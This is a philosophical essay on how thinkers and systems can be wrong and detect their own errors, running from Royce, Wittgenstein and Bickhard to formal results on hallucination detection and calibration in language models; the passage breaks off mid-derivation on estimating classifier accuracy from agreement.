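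Royce illustrates the difficulty with two men, John and Thomas. When John thinks about Thomas, he has in mind only his idea of Thomas, which Royce calls a phantom. John cannot be wrong about the phantom, because it has whatever character he gives it. He also seems unable to be wrong about the real Thomas, who never enters his thought. Yet people do make mistakes about each other. A third thinker whose thought included both men could compare John's phantom with the real Thomas, and Royce concludes that such a thinker must exist.

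He models this inclusion on an ordinary case. Someone looks at a red patch, judges that it is red, and considers and rejects the judgment that it is blue. She is aware of the perception, the true judgment and the false one together, so she can see which judgment fits the perception. The Absolute would be related to everybody's thoughts as she is to these.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004) explains the argument with mislaid keys. A man thinks his keys are on the table, then finds them in his pocket. He meant his actual keys all along, including facts about them he didn't know, so he doesn't conclude that the keys he was thinking about never existed. On Royce's view, the man's thought could be about those facts only if they were present to some mind with which his own is or could be connected.

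Royce raises the same difficulty about time that the rower had. The expectation is over when the event arrives, so he asks what makes the expectation and the later thought of the event about the same moment. He answers that every moment is present at once to the infinite thought.

Mander writes in *Royce's Argument for the Absolute* that contemporaries such as William James received the argument well, and that it is now largely forgotten only because fashions changed. But George Santayana, who had studied under Royce, thought the argument depended on "a romantic equivocation", as Pratt (2010) reports in *All Our Puzzles will Disappear*. Pratt thinks Royce was right to start from error but wrong about how thoughts pick out their objects.

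### Picking out an object without knowing it

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, made this criticism in a review that *Popular Science Monthly* turned down in 1885. According to Pratt, Peirce thought Royce treated the subject of a judgment as whatever fits a general description. Peirce held that a description never picks out a particular thing, and that people need an index to do that, a sign that works like a pointing finger and indicates a thing without describing it.

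This directly challenges premise 3, and Royce's own penholder example supports the challenge. He supposes that the two rooms are alike apart from the penholders, so no one could tell from a description of the room which penholder he meant. He meant *this* one, and the word "this" works by pointing. In a similar case from Pratt, a person in the desert sees a car on the horizon and judges that it is an old Pontiac. She has picked out the car by looking at it, so she can be wrong about its make. If there are a dozen cars on the horizon, she needs something more, such as a number on the car's side that she can radio to an observer in a nearer tower.

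Causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and others developed in the 1970s, extend the point to things that nobody in the conversation can see. Kripke imagines someone who has heard only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved a famous theorem. Suppose a man named Schmidt had proved it and Gödel had stolen the proof. The description would then fit Schmidt, but the speaker would still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man who was given it. John can likewise think of the real Thomas because Thomas's words and actions produced John's idea of him.

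Royce considers a case with this kind of causal link. Two men spend their whole lives in separate closed rooms, and a lantern device throws pictures on each man's wall that come from the other's room. The first man takes his pictures to show another room somewhere. Royce denies that he can make mistakes about the second man's room, since he has never seen it and can think only of the pictures. On a causal theory he can make such mistakes, because that room produced the pictures, though he has no way to find out when he has made one. This seems the better description. Royce argues that the man isn't thinking about the room because he could never compare the pictures with it, but it is hard to see why that follows.

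The causal theory has a version of Royce's problem. On a dark night a cow may cause someone to think "horse". If a thought were about whatever causes it, this one would be about horses or cows in the dark, and it would be true. The theorist has to say which causes determine what a thought is about. Philosophers still disagree about this, but none of the main proposals requires an infinite knower.

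William James, Royce's friend at Harvard, came to think that a thought's practical consequences could connect it with its object. His example, from 1904, is a man who thinks of Memorial Hall, ten minutes' walk away, with only a dim image of it in his mind. If he can walk there and recognise the building as the one he had in mind, he was thinking of that hall, however dim the image. The man with the keys also fits this account. His thought leads him to look on the table, then in his pocket, and he stops when he finds the thing that opens his door. This search both connects his thought with the keys and reveals his mistake.

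James admits that people never follow most of their thoughts to the end. He calls someone who *could* walk to the hall a virtual knower of it, so his account depends on what would happen if the person went. Royce had already made an objection that applies to this account.

### A possible or an actual judge

Near the end of his chapter, Royce imagines an impatient critic, whom he names after Plato's Thrasymachus. The critic says that an error is a thought that a judge *would* find false if he compared it with its object, and that no such judge has to exist. Royce answers that a bare possibility is nothing, so if an error is possible, something actual must make it possible. He compares a separate judgment, waiting for a merely possible judge to test it, to a foolish man in a wood who says he may have lost his way but has no idea where he is going. The man explains that someone wiser might work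 out his goal and see that he is walking away from it.

Even if possibilities need actual grounds, the ground need not be a mind. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the man's thought is about the keys in the pocket, and he thinks they are on the table. These facts are enough to make it true that anyone who compared the thought with the keys would find a mismatch.

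Royce says that a merely possible judge could not determine which object John's thought had. He also says that a fair judge would have to use the object that the thought already had independently of the judge. These claims are in tension. If John's thought was already about Thomas, it did not need the judge to supply an object. If it had no definite object, the judge would be choosing one for John, who could fairly object that he never meant it. Royce replies that John's thought is a fragment of the judge's thought, which completes what John only half intended. But this reply assumes the inclusive mind that the argument was supposed to establish.

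A realist can say more simply that the keys exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. Royce later answered that thought could never reach objects wholly independent of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hudgins (1999), in *Royce and Perry on Realism and Idealism*, shows that Royce took this independence to be mutual, so that neither the idea nor its object need vary with the other. Ralph Barton Perry, a realist of the next generation, tried to define independence in a way that avoids this consequence. The example of the keys suggests why this might be possible. The keys do not depend on the man's thoughts about them, but his thoughts can depend on the keys, since he has handled them every day. Hudgins concludes that Perry's position was consistent and that Royce's objections were weaker than Royce claimed.

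The last step, to a single infinite thought, is also weak, because even if every error needed some wider thought, different errors might need different ones. In symbols, $\forall e\,\exists t$ (for every error there is a thought that contains it) does not imply $\exists t\,\forall e$ (there is one thought that contains every error). Royce answers that people can also be wrong about how things are related, so the wider thought must hold all relations together. This reply helps with errors about the universe as a whole, but only if Royce has already shown that errors require an actual thought to contain them.

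### What finding an error requires

The argument works much better as an account of how anyone *finds* an error. A thought is false if it has an object and fails to fit it. To discover that it is false, someone needs a standpoint that includes both the judgment and something to check it against. The man with the keys has this standpoint when he feels them in his pocket and remembers thinking they were on the table. If he had forgotten the thought, he would have found his keys without discovering his mistake. The man with the lantern pictures remembers all his judgments about the other room, but can check them only against more pictures. He might notice that two of them conflict, but he would not detect a steady distortion in the lantern.

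An infinite judge would not help either man unless he learned its verdict. Pratt reports Peirce's complaint that Royce ignored the "Outward Clash", the experience of meeting something that resists one's beliefs. In Royce's 1885 account, the Absolute registers the error, but the person who made it may never notice.

Royce later brought the wider view closer to the people who make mistakes. In 1912 he wrote that the test of an opinion is its relation to the whole of life, so far as that whole is accessible. In *The Problem of Christianity* (1913) he replaced the Absolute with a community whose members interpret one another's thoughts. Pratt adds that the wider view can also belong to one individual who reinterprets her own past. This version is the relevant one for an AI system on its own, because it allows the system to judge an earlier state from a later one.

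The later state can judge by a bad standard, however. Pratt raises this objection against Peirce, who trusted methods of inquiry that are good at exposing mistakes. If people judge a production method only by its efficiency, it could pass that test for years while using up the resources they depend on. Without a wider view, they would discover that the test itself was the mistake only when production failed.

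Royce's wider thought includes both a judgment and the object the judgment is about. When Gemma reread its trivia answers, it had the judgment, but to find an error it also needed some information about the question that did not come solely from the answer.

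## Failed predictions as evidence of error from within

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who can check his judgments only against his own impression of them. The man keeps a diary of a sensation he cannot describe in any public language, and writes "S" each time he thinks it has come back. He gave "S" its meaning by concentrating on the sensation when it first occurred. If he later writes "S" for a different sensation, he may misremember the first one as having been the same. Wittgenstein concludes that talk of "right" has no place here, because "whatever is going to seem right to me is right" (quoted in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*).

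*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains the remark with the word "table", which means something because some uses of it are clearly correct and others clearly incorrect. The diarist has no such distinction for "S". Scholars disagree about how much Wittgenstein wanted to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a tension between passages where he seems to state controversial doctrines and others where he says philosophy should not offer any. On any reading, the diarist has nothing besides the judgment itself to settle whether the judgment is right, and a system needs access to such an independent check to find its own errors.

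In section 270, Wittgenstein changes the case by having the diarist discover that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows his blood pressure rising. The diarist can now use an entry to predict a rise, and the prediction can fail. But Wittgenstein adds that it no longer matters whether the diarist recognised the sensation correctly. The instrument tests the prediction about blood pressure but not the original judgment about the sensation.

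### Errors that only an observer can see

If thoughts represent whatever causes them, then someone who takes a cow for a horse on a dark night is not making a mistake, because the thought means "horse or cow". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor published a first solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He argued that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows in the dark cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause them if cows never did. So the thought means "horse", and applying it to a cow is an error.

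Fred Dretske argues that an internal state can come to represent a condition through learning. As an animal learns, the state comes to control a behaviour because it occurs together with a condition the behaviour needs to succeed. The state then represents that condition, even when the condition is absent. Ruth Millikan appeals instead to natural selection, arguing that a frog's visual state can represent food because such states led its ancestors to food. The state misrepresents when the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

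*Naturalizing Semantics* argues that neither Fodor nor Dretske explains error. Even if their theories and Millikan's succeed, the explanations depend on knowing the animal's history, or what would happen if there were no horses, and the animal knows neither. Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, illustrates this with Millikan's example of a lion that suddenly comes into existence and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. On her theory, the new lion's organs have no functions because they have no evolutionary history, yet the two animals would behave identically. Bickhard infers that the history makes no difference to what happens inside either lion, so neither can use it to find out what its states represent. Even if a lion knew what they represent, it would still have to compare that content with the thing in front of it, which is Kant's circle again.

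Bickhard therefore requires a theory of representation to allow for system-detectable error, meaning error that the system itself can register, however fallibly and occasionally. He thinks a theory that does not allow for it is refuted, because an animal that could not detect its errors could not learn from them. This requirement seems too strong. The man with the mislaid keys was wrong before he had any way of knowing it, and a theory of what made him wrong need not also explain how he found out. Since animals do learn, something in them must detect failures, but it need not be what gives their states content.

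### Bickhard's account

Bickhard proposes that a representation is fundamentally an indication of what the system can do next. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a closed glass door that its camera cannot detect.

1. The camera finds no obstacle, which puts the robot in a certain internal state. The state distinguishes this corridor from those that would have produced a different state, but it does not yet represent anything about the corridor. Bickhard calls this contact, as opposed to content.
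2. The state sets up an indication that the robot can drive forward two metres. The indication comes with a range of expected internal outcomes: the wheel counter will reach 200, and the switch in the bumper will stay open.
3. The indication presupposes that the corridor allows such a drive. It is therefore true or false before the robot moves, and in this case it is false.
4. The robot drives. The counter stops at 120 and the switch closes.
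5. These values fall outside the expected range, and a circuit that compares them with the range registers the failure.

The robot compares what it was prepared for with what then happened inside it, and it has access to both. No part of it has compared a picture of the corridor with the corridor itself. The switch's signal doesn't have to be accurate either, whereas the unknown witness in Kant's court would have to be honest. Even if the switch closed because of a loose wire, the robot was still wrong to expect it to stay open.

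But the robot has found only that an expectation about its own counter and switch was false. If the cause was a loose wire, it would be wrong to conclude that the corridor is blocked. Berkeley didn't need a further conclusion of this kind, because he thought the rower's error about the oar was only a wrong expectation about further ideas. Bickhard wants representations of objects, and builds them from many connected indications. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over to see the back, or chew it, and each of these leads to the others. These possibilities remain if she puts the block in a box and leaves the room, but not if someone burns it. She therefore has many ways to find out if she is wrong about the block.

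Simpler creatures have fewer ways to discover their errors. Bickhard's simplest example is a bacterium that swims when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. If a useless chemical set off the same receptors, the bacterium would swim towards it and starve, perhaps without registering any failure. Fodor thought frogs might be similarly unable to tell when they have snapped at the wrong thing. *Representation and Rationality* points out that Macbeth can discover his error by reaching for the dagger he sees and finding nothing in his hand.

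A frog that swallows a pellet is an awkward case for Bickhard. If nothing the frog anticipates fails when it swallows the pellet, its state seems to indicate only something it can snap at and swallow, which the pellet is. Bickhard must either find an anticipation that fails later, such as being nourished, or deny that the frog made a mistake. Millikan can say that the frog made a mistake and will never know it.

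### What this implies for AI systems

In *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, Bickhard and Terveen (1995) concluded that AI research had reached an impasse because it mistakenly treated representation as encoding. In Morse code, three dots stand for "s", but only for people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that connects them. Similarly, the codes in a computer have content for its programmers and users, but the computer can manipulate them without being able to tell when one is false. Bickhard and Terveen proposed building systems that represent the world by anticipating the results of their own interactions with it.

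The delivery robot is a system of this kind, but on Bickhard's account a failed interaction is a failure *for* the system only if such interactions help keep the system in existence. A bacterium has to keep taking in energy or it falls apart, whereas the robot can sit unused for a year. On a strict reading, then, the robot's failed drive is an error only for its owners. Even so, the mismatch can stop the motors and change the route, so the robot can have and use information about the error whether or not the error counts as its own.

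A language model's probabilities for the next token are also predictions. During training, the next token comes from a text that the model did not write, so its predictions can fail, and the training program adjusts the model accordingly. When the model answers a question, however, it produces the next token itself. A random draw may pick an unlikely token, but that gives the model no information about the man whose birthday it is trying to recall. If the model can act, its predictions can fail again. For example, it may run a program it has written and get an error message it did not expect, much as the robot got a signal from its bumper.

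### Prediction error in a generative model

Predictive processing extends this idea to perception. Pain and Mann explain that the theory treats the brain as a hypothesis tester, which uses a model of the world to predict its sensory input and revises the model when the input differs from the prediction. This difference is the prediction error. Researchers call the model generative because it can produce the predicted input. *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* reports that many philosophers count the model as a representation because its internal structure mirrors that of its target.

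Jakob Hohwy applied the theory to misrepresentation in *The Predictive Mind* (2013). Kiefer (2014), in *Chapter 8*, discussed his treatment, and the two later worked on the problem together. In *content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018), Kiefer and Hohwy define one measure of misrepresentation that is accessible to the system and another that depends on the facts. The accessible measure uses two probability distributions over the possible causes $z$ of an input $x$. One, $q(z)$, is the system's working estimate. The other, $p(z \mid x)$, is what its generative model implies once the input has arrived. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

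$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the robot starts out giving a 5% probability to an obstacle that its camera has missed. According to its model, the bumper switch closes on 95% of drives into an obstacle and on 2% of clear drives. When the switch closes, the model implies that the probability of an obstacle is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.71.$$

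The divergence is about 1.01 if the robot's working estimate stays at 5%, and falls to zero if the estimate moves to 71%. In realistic models, $p(z \mid x)$ is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the system instead minimises free energy, which is the divergence plus the surprise of the input, $-\ln p(x)$. The system can calculate this sum without knowing either part.

A divergence of zero means that the robot believes what its own model implies. If a loose wire closed the switch and the corridor is clear, the robot has moved from a nearly correct belief to a badly mistaken one, even though the divergence, which it can compute, has fallen. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore also need a measure of correspondence with the facts, which the robot has no independent way to compute.

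### Checking one representation against another

A system can also find a mismatch before it acts. If the robot has sonar as well as a camera, the camera may indicate a clear corridor while the sonar indicates a surface just ahead. The robot can register the conflict without touching the door. In *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), the philosopher Krystyna Bielecka bases her account of system-detectable error on this kind of coherence between representations. She keeps the view that biological functions determine what a state represents, and uses coherence to explain how the system detects that a state is wrong. This avoids the problem the frog poses for Bickhard, because the frog's state can be false even if the frog has nothing to check it against. Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski developed the approach in a 2020 chapter on error detection and representational mechanisms.

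The check works only to the extent that the two representations are independent. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares a man who checks one memory against another to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The camera and the sonar provide a better check because glass lets light through but reflects sound, so the sonar can detect glass in the corridor that two cameras would both miss.

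A system that tries to make its states cohere may also introduce errors, for instance by altering an accurate memory to fit a false belief. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, argues that apparent counterexamples to the idea that coherence leads towards truth do not defeat it as a principle of epistemic hygiene. This is plausible for a system that keeps getting new input, since its false beliefs are then checked more often, but much less plausible for one that only rearranges the information it already has.

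### Where the fault lies

A failed prediction shows that something was wrong, but not what. The robot expected an uneventful drive because it assumed a clear corridor, wheels that grip, a charged battery and a working switch. At least one of these assumptions was false, which leaves fifteen possible combinations of false assumptions. The robot can narrow them down by backing up and driving somewhere else. If the switch stays open there, a permanently faulty switch becomes unlikely. But each test relies on further assumptions, just as Kant's observer relied on optics when she decided which judgment about the tower to give up.

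The robot could also explain the mismatch away by revising its model so that the switch closes on half of all clear drives. The surprise of the collision would then drop from 2.71 to 0.65, and the robot would put the probability of an obstacle at only 9%. But the surprise of every uneventful drive would rise from 0.07 to 0.74, so a system that minimises prediction error over the long run would abandon this explanation, provided that it made enough other drives. A narrower explanation, that the switch sticks at this one spot, would add almost no surprise elsewhere. To rule it out, the robot would need a different kind of evidence about the same spot, such as a sonar reading.

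The robot may also lack the right explanation altogether. Choe (2022), in *[Philosophy] Critique of Bayesianism by Mark Bickhard*, quotes a passage in which Bickhard objects that Bayesian updating only moves probability among hypotheses the system already has. If the robot's model does not include solid things that a camera cannot see, no number of collisions will raise the probability of glass. The collisions may show that every available hypothesis predicts badly, which is a reason to look for a new one, but the robot needs some process other than updating to produce it.

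Some errors produce no mismatch. Suppose an engineer enters the wrong wheel size, so that each metre the robot measures is really 1.1 metres, and the robot then learns to judge distances by driving up to things. When a wall is eleven metres away, the robot estimates ten metres from its camera, measures ten metres on the way there, and touches the wall exactly when it expects to. It could drive around the building for years without a failed prediction and still be wrong about how long the corridor is.

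The reason DeepSeek's wrong birthdays went unchecked is simpler. Nothing it did next depended on whether any of them was right. If it had been able to search a register of births after answering "3 July", it would have expected to find that date, and an entry with an autumn date would have shown that the expectation was false.

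## What can be proved about estimating one's own accuracy

The robot with the wrong wheel size could never find its error by driving, because every measurement came out as it would have if the wheel size had been right. A similar argument limits how well any system can estimate its own accuracy. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions about dates of birth, gives each answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. Now imagine a second world where the model learned from the same text, but the true dates differ, so that the text is wrong about thirty more of these people and only 50 answers are right. The model's weights, hidden states, token probabilities and answers are identical in the two worlds.

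Let $s$ stand for everything the model computes, and let $f$ be any procedure that estimates accuracy from it. The estimate is $f(s)$ in both worlds, and

$$|f(s) - 0.8| + |f(s) - 0.5| \ge 0.3,$$

so it must be off by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. It makes no difference whether $f$ uses the stated confidence, a direction in the hidden states or a long chain of written reasoning, since all of these are the same too. Random sampling does not help either, because the samples come from the same distribution in both worlds.

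Such an estimate can still be good, but only if it depends on something besides the states, either an assumption that excludes one of the worlds or information from outside. The assumption may be sensible, since reference works rarely get thirty dates in a hundred wrong, but the model can't confirm it by examining its own states. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes a related point about learning in general. Without some assumption about the cases a learner will meet, nobody can claim that one way of generalising from its training data is better than another.

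A few labels are enough to tell these two worlds apart. If someone checks 20 of the answers at random and finds that 16 are right, that result is more than a hundred times as likely in the first world as in the second. Recalibration also needs labels, because the correct adjustment leaves 0.8 alone in the first world and lowers it to 0.5 in the second, while a procedure that uses only the states must do the same thing in both. The labels must also cover the kind of question being assessed, since two worlds could agree about every birthday that someone has checked and still differ about chemistry.

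### Learning what is false from true examples

The model in this example had a fixed amount of text. One might hope that a system with an endless supply of true statements could eventually work out which of its own statements are false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that this is often impossible. Their model has four parts:

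- a countable domain of statements;
- a list of possible worlds $L_1, L_2, \dots$, each of which is the set of statements that are true in that world;
- the actual world $K$, which an adversary picks from the list;
- a set $G$, which contains every statement the language model produces.

The language model hallucinates if $G$ contains any statement outside $K$. The adversary shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, as long as every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector may make finitely many queries about whether a given statement belongs to $G$ or to a given $L_i$. It then outputs whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if its outputs are all correct from some point on, although it need not identify that point. A list of worlds allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every $K$, every $G$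 and every order of presentation.

The detector can look up any of the model's outputs, so a system that could predict all its own outputs would have no advantage over the detector.

To see how detection can fail, take a list of worlds that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every finite set of numbers, the list has a world in which exactly those statements are true, and it has one more world in which all of them are true. Suppose the language model produces every statement. It then hallucinates in all the finite worlds but not in the infinite one. The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

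1. He shows statement 1 again and again. The world might be {1}, so a successful detector must at some point declare that the model hallucinates.
2. He then shows statement 2, and keeps repeating 1 and 2. The world might now be {1, 2}, so the detector must make the same declaration again.
3. He adds statement 3, then 4, and so on, each time waiting for the declaration.
4. Every statement eventually appears, so this is a legitimate presentation of the infinite world, where the model never hallucinates. The detector has given the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

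Gold's own result was about a learner that tries to name the world, which he called identifying a language in the limit. As *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains, he showed that no learner can do this for any list that includes all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. In 1980 Dana Angluin found exactly which lists are learnable. Each world on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements. Any other world on the list that is a proper subset of this one must lack at least one of those statements. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess this world without risking a guess that is too large. Gold's infinite world has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its statements is itself a world on the list.

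For some other infinite lists, the learner can easily identify the world. Suppose the true statements in world $L_i$ are the multiples of $i$. The learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, which equals $i$ once $i$ has appeared. If the world is the even numbers and the language model produces multiples of 3, the detector will settle on the even numbers and find that 3 is not among them.

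Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that a list of worlds allows hallucination detection if and only if it allows identification. Proving that identification allows detection is straightforward. A detector can run the identification procedure, which eventually settles on the actual world, while checking more and more of the model's outputs against the current guess. If any output is false, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps.

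The other direction uses a detector to build a learner. True examples eventually rule out any candidate world that lacks some true statement, but they never contradict a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones. The learner therefore also runs the detector on each candidate, treating the candidate as a language model's output, and the detector eventually rejects those that include false statements. The learner always guesses the first candidate on the list that has survived both tests. Since only finitely many candidates come before the actual world, the learner eventually settles on it permanently.

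Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list of infinite worlds, some algorithm eventually produces only new true statements. So for some lists, a system can learn to stop making false statements even though no detector can reliably tell whether a given system makes any.

With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable list. The adversary must now go through the whole domain and label each statement true or false. The detector reports that the model hallucinates once it reaches a statement that is labelled false and that the model produces. This never happens if the model produces only true statements, and it happens after some finite time if the model produces a false one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes Gold's similar solution for his own list, which is to guess the infinite world until a false statement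 appears. The world must then be finite.

Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as support for training with human feedback. This support is limited because the detector in the proof only looks up statements that have already been labelled, whereas a practical detector is useful for classifying statements that nobody has labelled yet. Xu objects that a trained detector also has to generalise to new cases, so it can be wrong in the same way as the model it checks.

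### How far the theorem applies to real systems

Karbasi and colleagues use an adversary for simplicity, and they say the results also hold for data drawn at random. They also leave out prompts, errors in the training text and limits on computing power. They argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so the impossibility result should hold for real systems too.

But other features of the model make the task harder than the practical one. Even one false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination, and the same detector has to work in every world on the list. A developer would usually be satisfied with a good estimate of how often the system is wrong on the questions people ask. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it would be easier to detect only when the density of false statements exceeds some threshold.

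The result also depends on which worlds are on the list, and facts often have more structure than Gold's numbered statements. A person has exactly one birthday, so each true statement about a birthday rules out all other dates for that person. If every world on the list gives each person exactly one birthday, no world is a proper subset of another. Angluin's condition then holds, and true examples are enough in the limit. A detector could flag "3 July" as soon as the real date appeared. DeepSeek's wrong birthdays fall under the two-worlds argument rather than this impossibility result, because a finite text leaves out many people's birthdays.

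There are also limits when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, discuss problems such as dividing a treatment between two drugs so that the patient gets the full dose in the shortest time. The dose rates can be given as programs that compute more and more digits. If the rates are equal, any division is optimal, but no finite number of digits establishes that they are equal. They state that if an AI always answers such problems, however people phrase them, detecting its wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the problems. Even a checker that uses randomness cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of being right on every input. An AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid wrong answers altogether. Most everyday questions state their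 numbers outright, so this limit probably explains few of the errors that language models make.

### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

A theorem about weather forecasting seems much more encouraging. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, which means that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and he updates them on everything he observes. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if not, and let $\pi_i$ be the forecast he made the day before. An examiner picks test days by any rule that uses only information available in advance, such as "every day with a forecast near 30%". Dawid proves that if the rule picks infinitely many days, then the forecaster gives probability 1 to

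$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(Y_{i_j} - \pi_{i_j}\bigr) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty,$$

where $i_1, i_2, \dots$ are the days picked. He is certain, in other words, that he will be calibrated in the long run.

This is because he expects each difference $Y_i - \pi_i$ to be zero on average, given what he knows the day before. If he thought rain was more likely than his forecast, he would already have raised the forecast. From his point of view, the differences are like winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes, where the average winnings per round tend to zero.

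The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns the outcomes. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent person who does not learn them expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he regards the events as independent. The model with the 100 birthdays does not learn the outcomes either. If it treats its answers as independent, each with probability 0.8 of being right, the chance that 50 or fewer are right is about two in a hundred billion, so the assumption of independence practically rules out the second world.

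It could instead give the second world a probability of 10%. To keep its confidence at 0.8, it would have to expect an accuracy of about 0.83 in the other world. Its answers would no longer be independent, because each wrong answer would make the second world more likely and so lower the chance that the others were right. Harrison (1977) argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* that a person who is unsure of his own calibration never regards any two events as independent.

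Feedback is very useful if the forecaster gives some probability to the truth from the start. Suppose a model initially gives equal probability to an accuracy of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.5, so its confidence in each answer is 0.65. After 20 answers, 10 of them right, it will give about 99% probability to an accuracy of 0.5, and its confidence will be close to 0.50. Dawid points out that a forecaster whose hypotheses include the true process will, under mild conditions, become calibrated. But if the model's true accuracy is 0.3, to which it gave no probability, its confidence will settle at 0.5 and stay there even if it keeps getting 70% of its answers wrong.

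### What it means to give miscalibration probability zero

The model would also be certain that this could not happen. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the event $M$ that he stays miscalibrated forever. If evidence $E$ has positive probability, then

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E)} = 0,$$

where the numerator is just the probability of $E$ and $M$ together. No finite record of failures can make him suspect that he is permanently miscalibrated.

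Dawid illustrates this with a forecaster who states a median for each day's maximum temperature, meaning he thinks the temperature is as likely to be above it as below. Suppose it is above the median on 80 of the first 100 days. The forecaster regards those days as independent tosses of a fair coin, so he thinks the probability of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. Yet he still thinks the next day's temperature has a probability of one half of exceeding its median. He may have raised his medians after the warm days, but the next forecast already includes everything he can learn under his own probabilities. He must, as Dawid puts it, "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

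Dawid did not think a sensible person should accept this. If it rained on only 20% of the days when a forecaster said 30%, the natural response is to say 20% in future. But a coherent forecaster cannot do that, because he had already taken his poor record into account when he arrived at 30%. Dawid recommends that people treat their own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors would modify or discard if its predictions kept failing. He admits that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to work better.

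In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem and found its conclusion reasonable. He argued that coherence is only internal consistency, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others is coherent too. Kadane also noted that no human could state in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, as the theorem requires. If real forecasters' probabilities were only approximate to begin with, they can therefore revise them after a bad record without contradicting an earlier plan.

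Dawid doubted that any coherent set of probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. Oakes imagines a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast $x$. The chance is $x + \tfrac12$ if $x$ is at most one half, and $1 - x$ otherwise. A forecast of 30% produces an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% produces a 20% chance. No forecast matches the chance it produces, so no forecaster can be calibrated there.

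*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses a simpler opponent, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Belot notes that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can win some variants of this game, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998, but such a forecaster still needs to learn the outcomes.

Belot's main claim is that forecasters typically fail to be calibrated. He imagines two players who take turns adding blocks of days to an endless record of snowy and snowless days, with the second player trying to spoil the forecaster's calibration. At each turn, she can add enough days on which the weather goes against the forecast to push the average discrepancy past 0.25, either on the days with high forecasts or on those with low ones, so she always wins. The records on which the forecaster is calibrated therefore form a "meagre"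 set, which is negligible in the topological sense. Belot doubts that rationality can require people to be certain of success when they know it is so rare among the possibilities.

Belot made a broader version of this charge in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply that the sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads tends to one half are also a meagre set, so by Belot's standard it would be arrogant to be certain that a fair coin will come up heads about half the time in the long run. Someone who gave probability zero to every meagre set would have to be certain that the share of heads will swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024) shows that the conflict is not universal. For several classes of problem, the cases in which a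 Bayesian learns the truth are topologically typical, but every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which those cases are not typical.

The reply is right that topology should not be used to measure how likely failure is, but Dawid's difficulty remains because it does not depend on topology. The forecaster's certainty that he is calibrated follows from his coherence alone, so he would have it whether his forecasts were accurate or he was in the world Oakes describes. An AI system's certainty that it is calibrated is therefore not evidence that it is.

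### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In some cases an assumption can take the place of labels by connecting accuracy with something a system can observe. Suppose three classifiers each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and nobody knows the right answers. Let two of them have error rates $e$ and $e'$, and assume that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

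$$a = (1-e)(1-e') + ee', \quad \text{which gives} \quad 2a - 1 = (1-2e)(1-2e').$$

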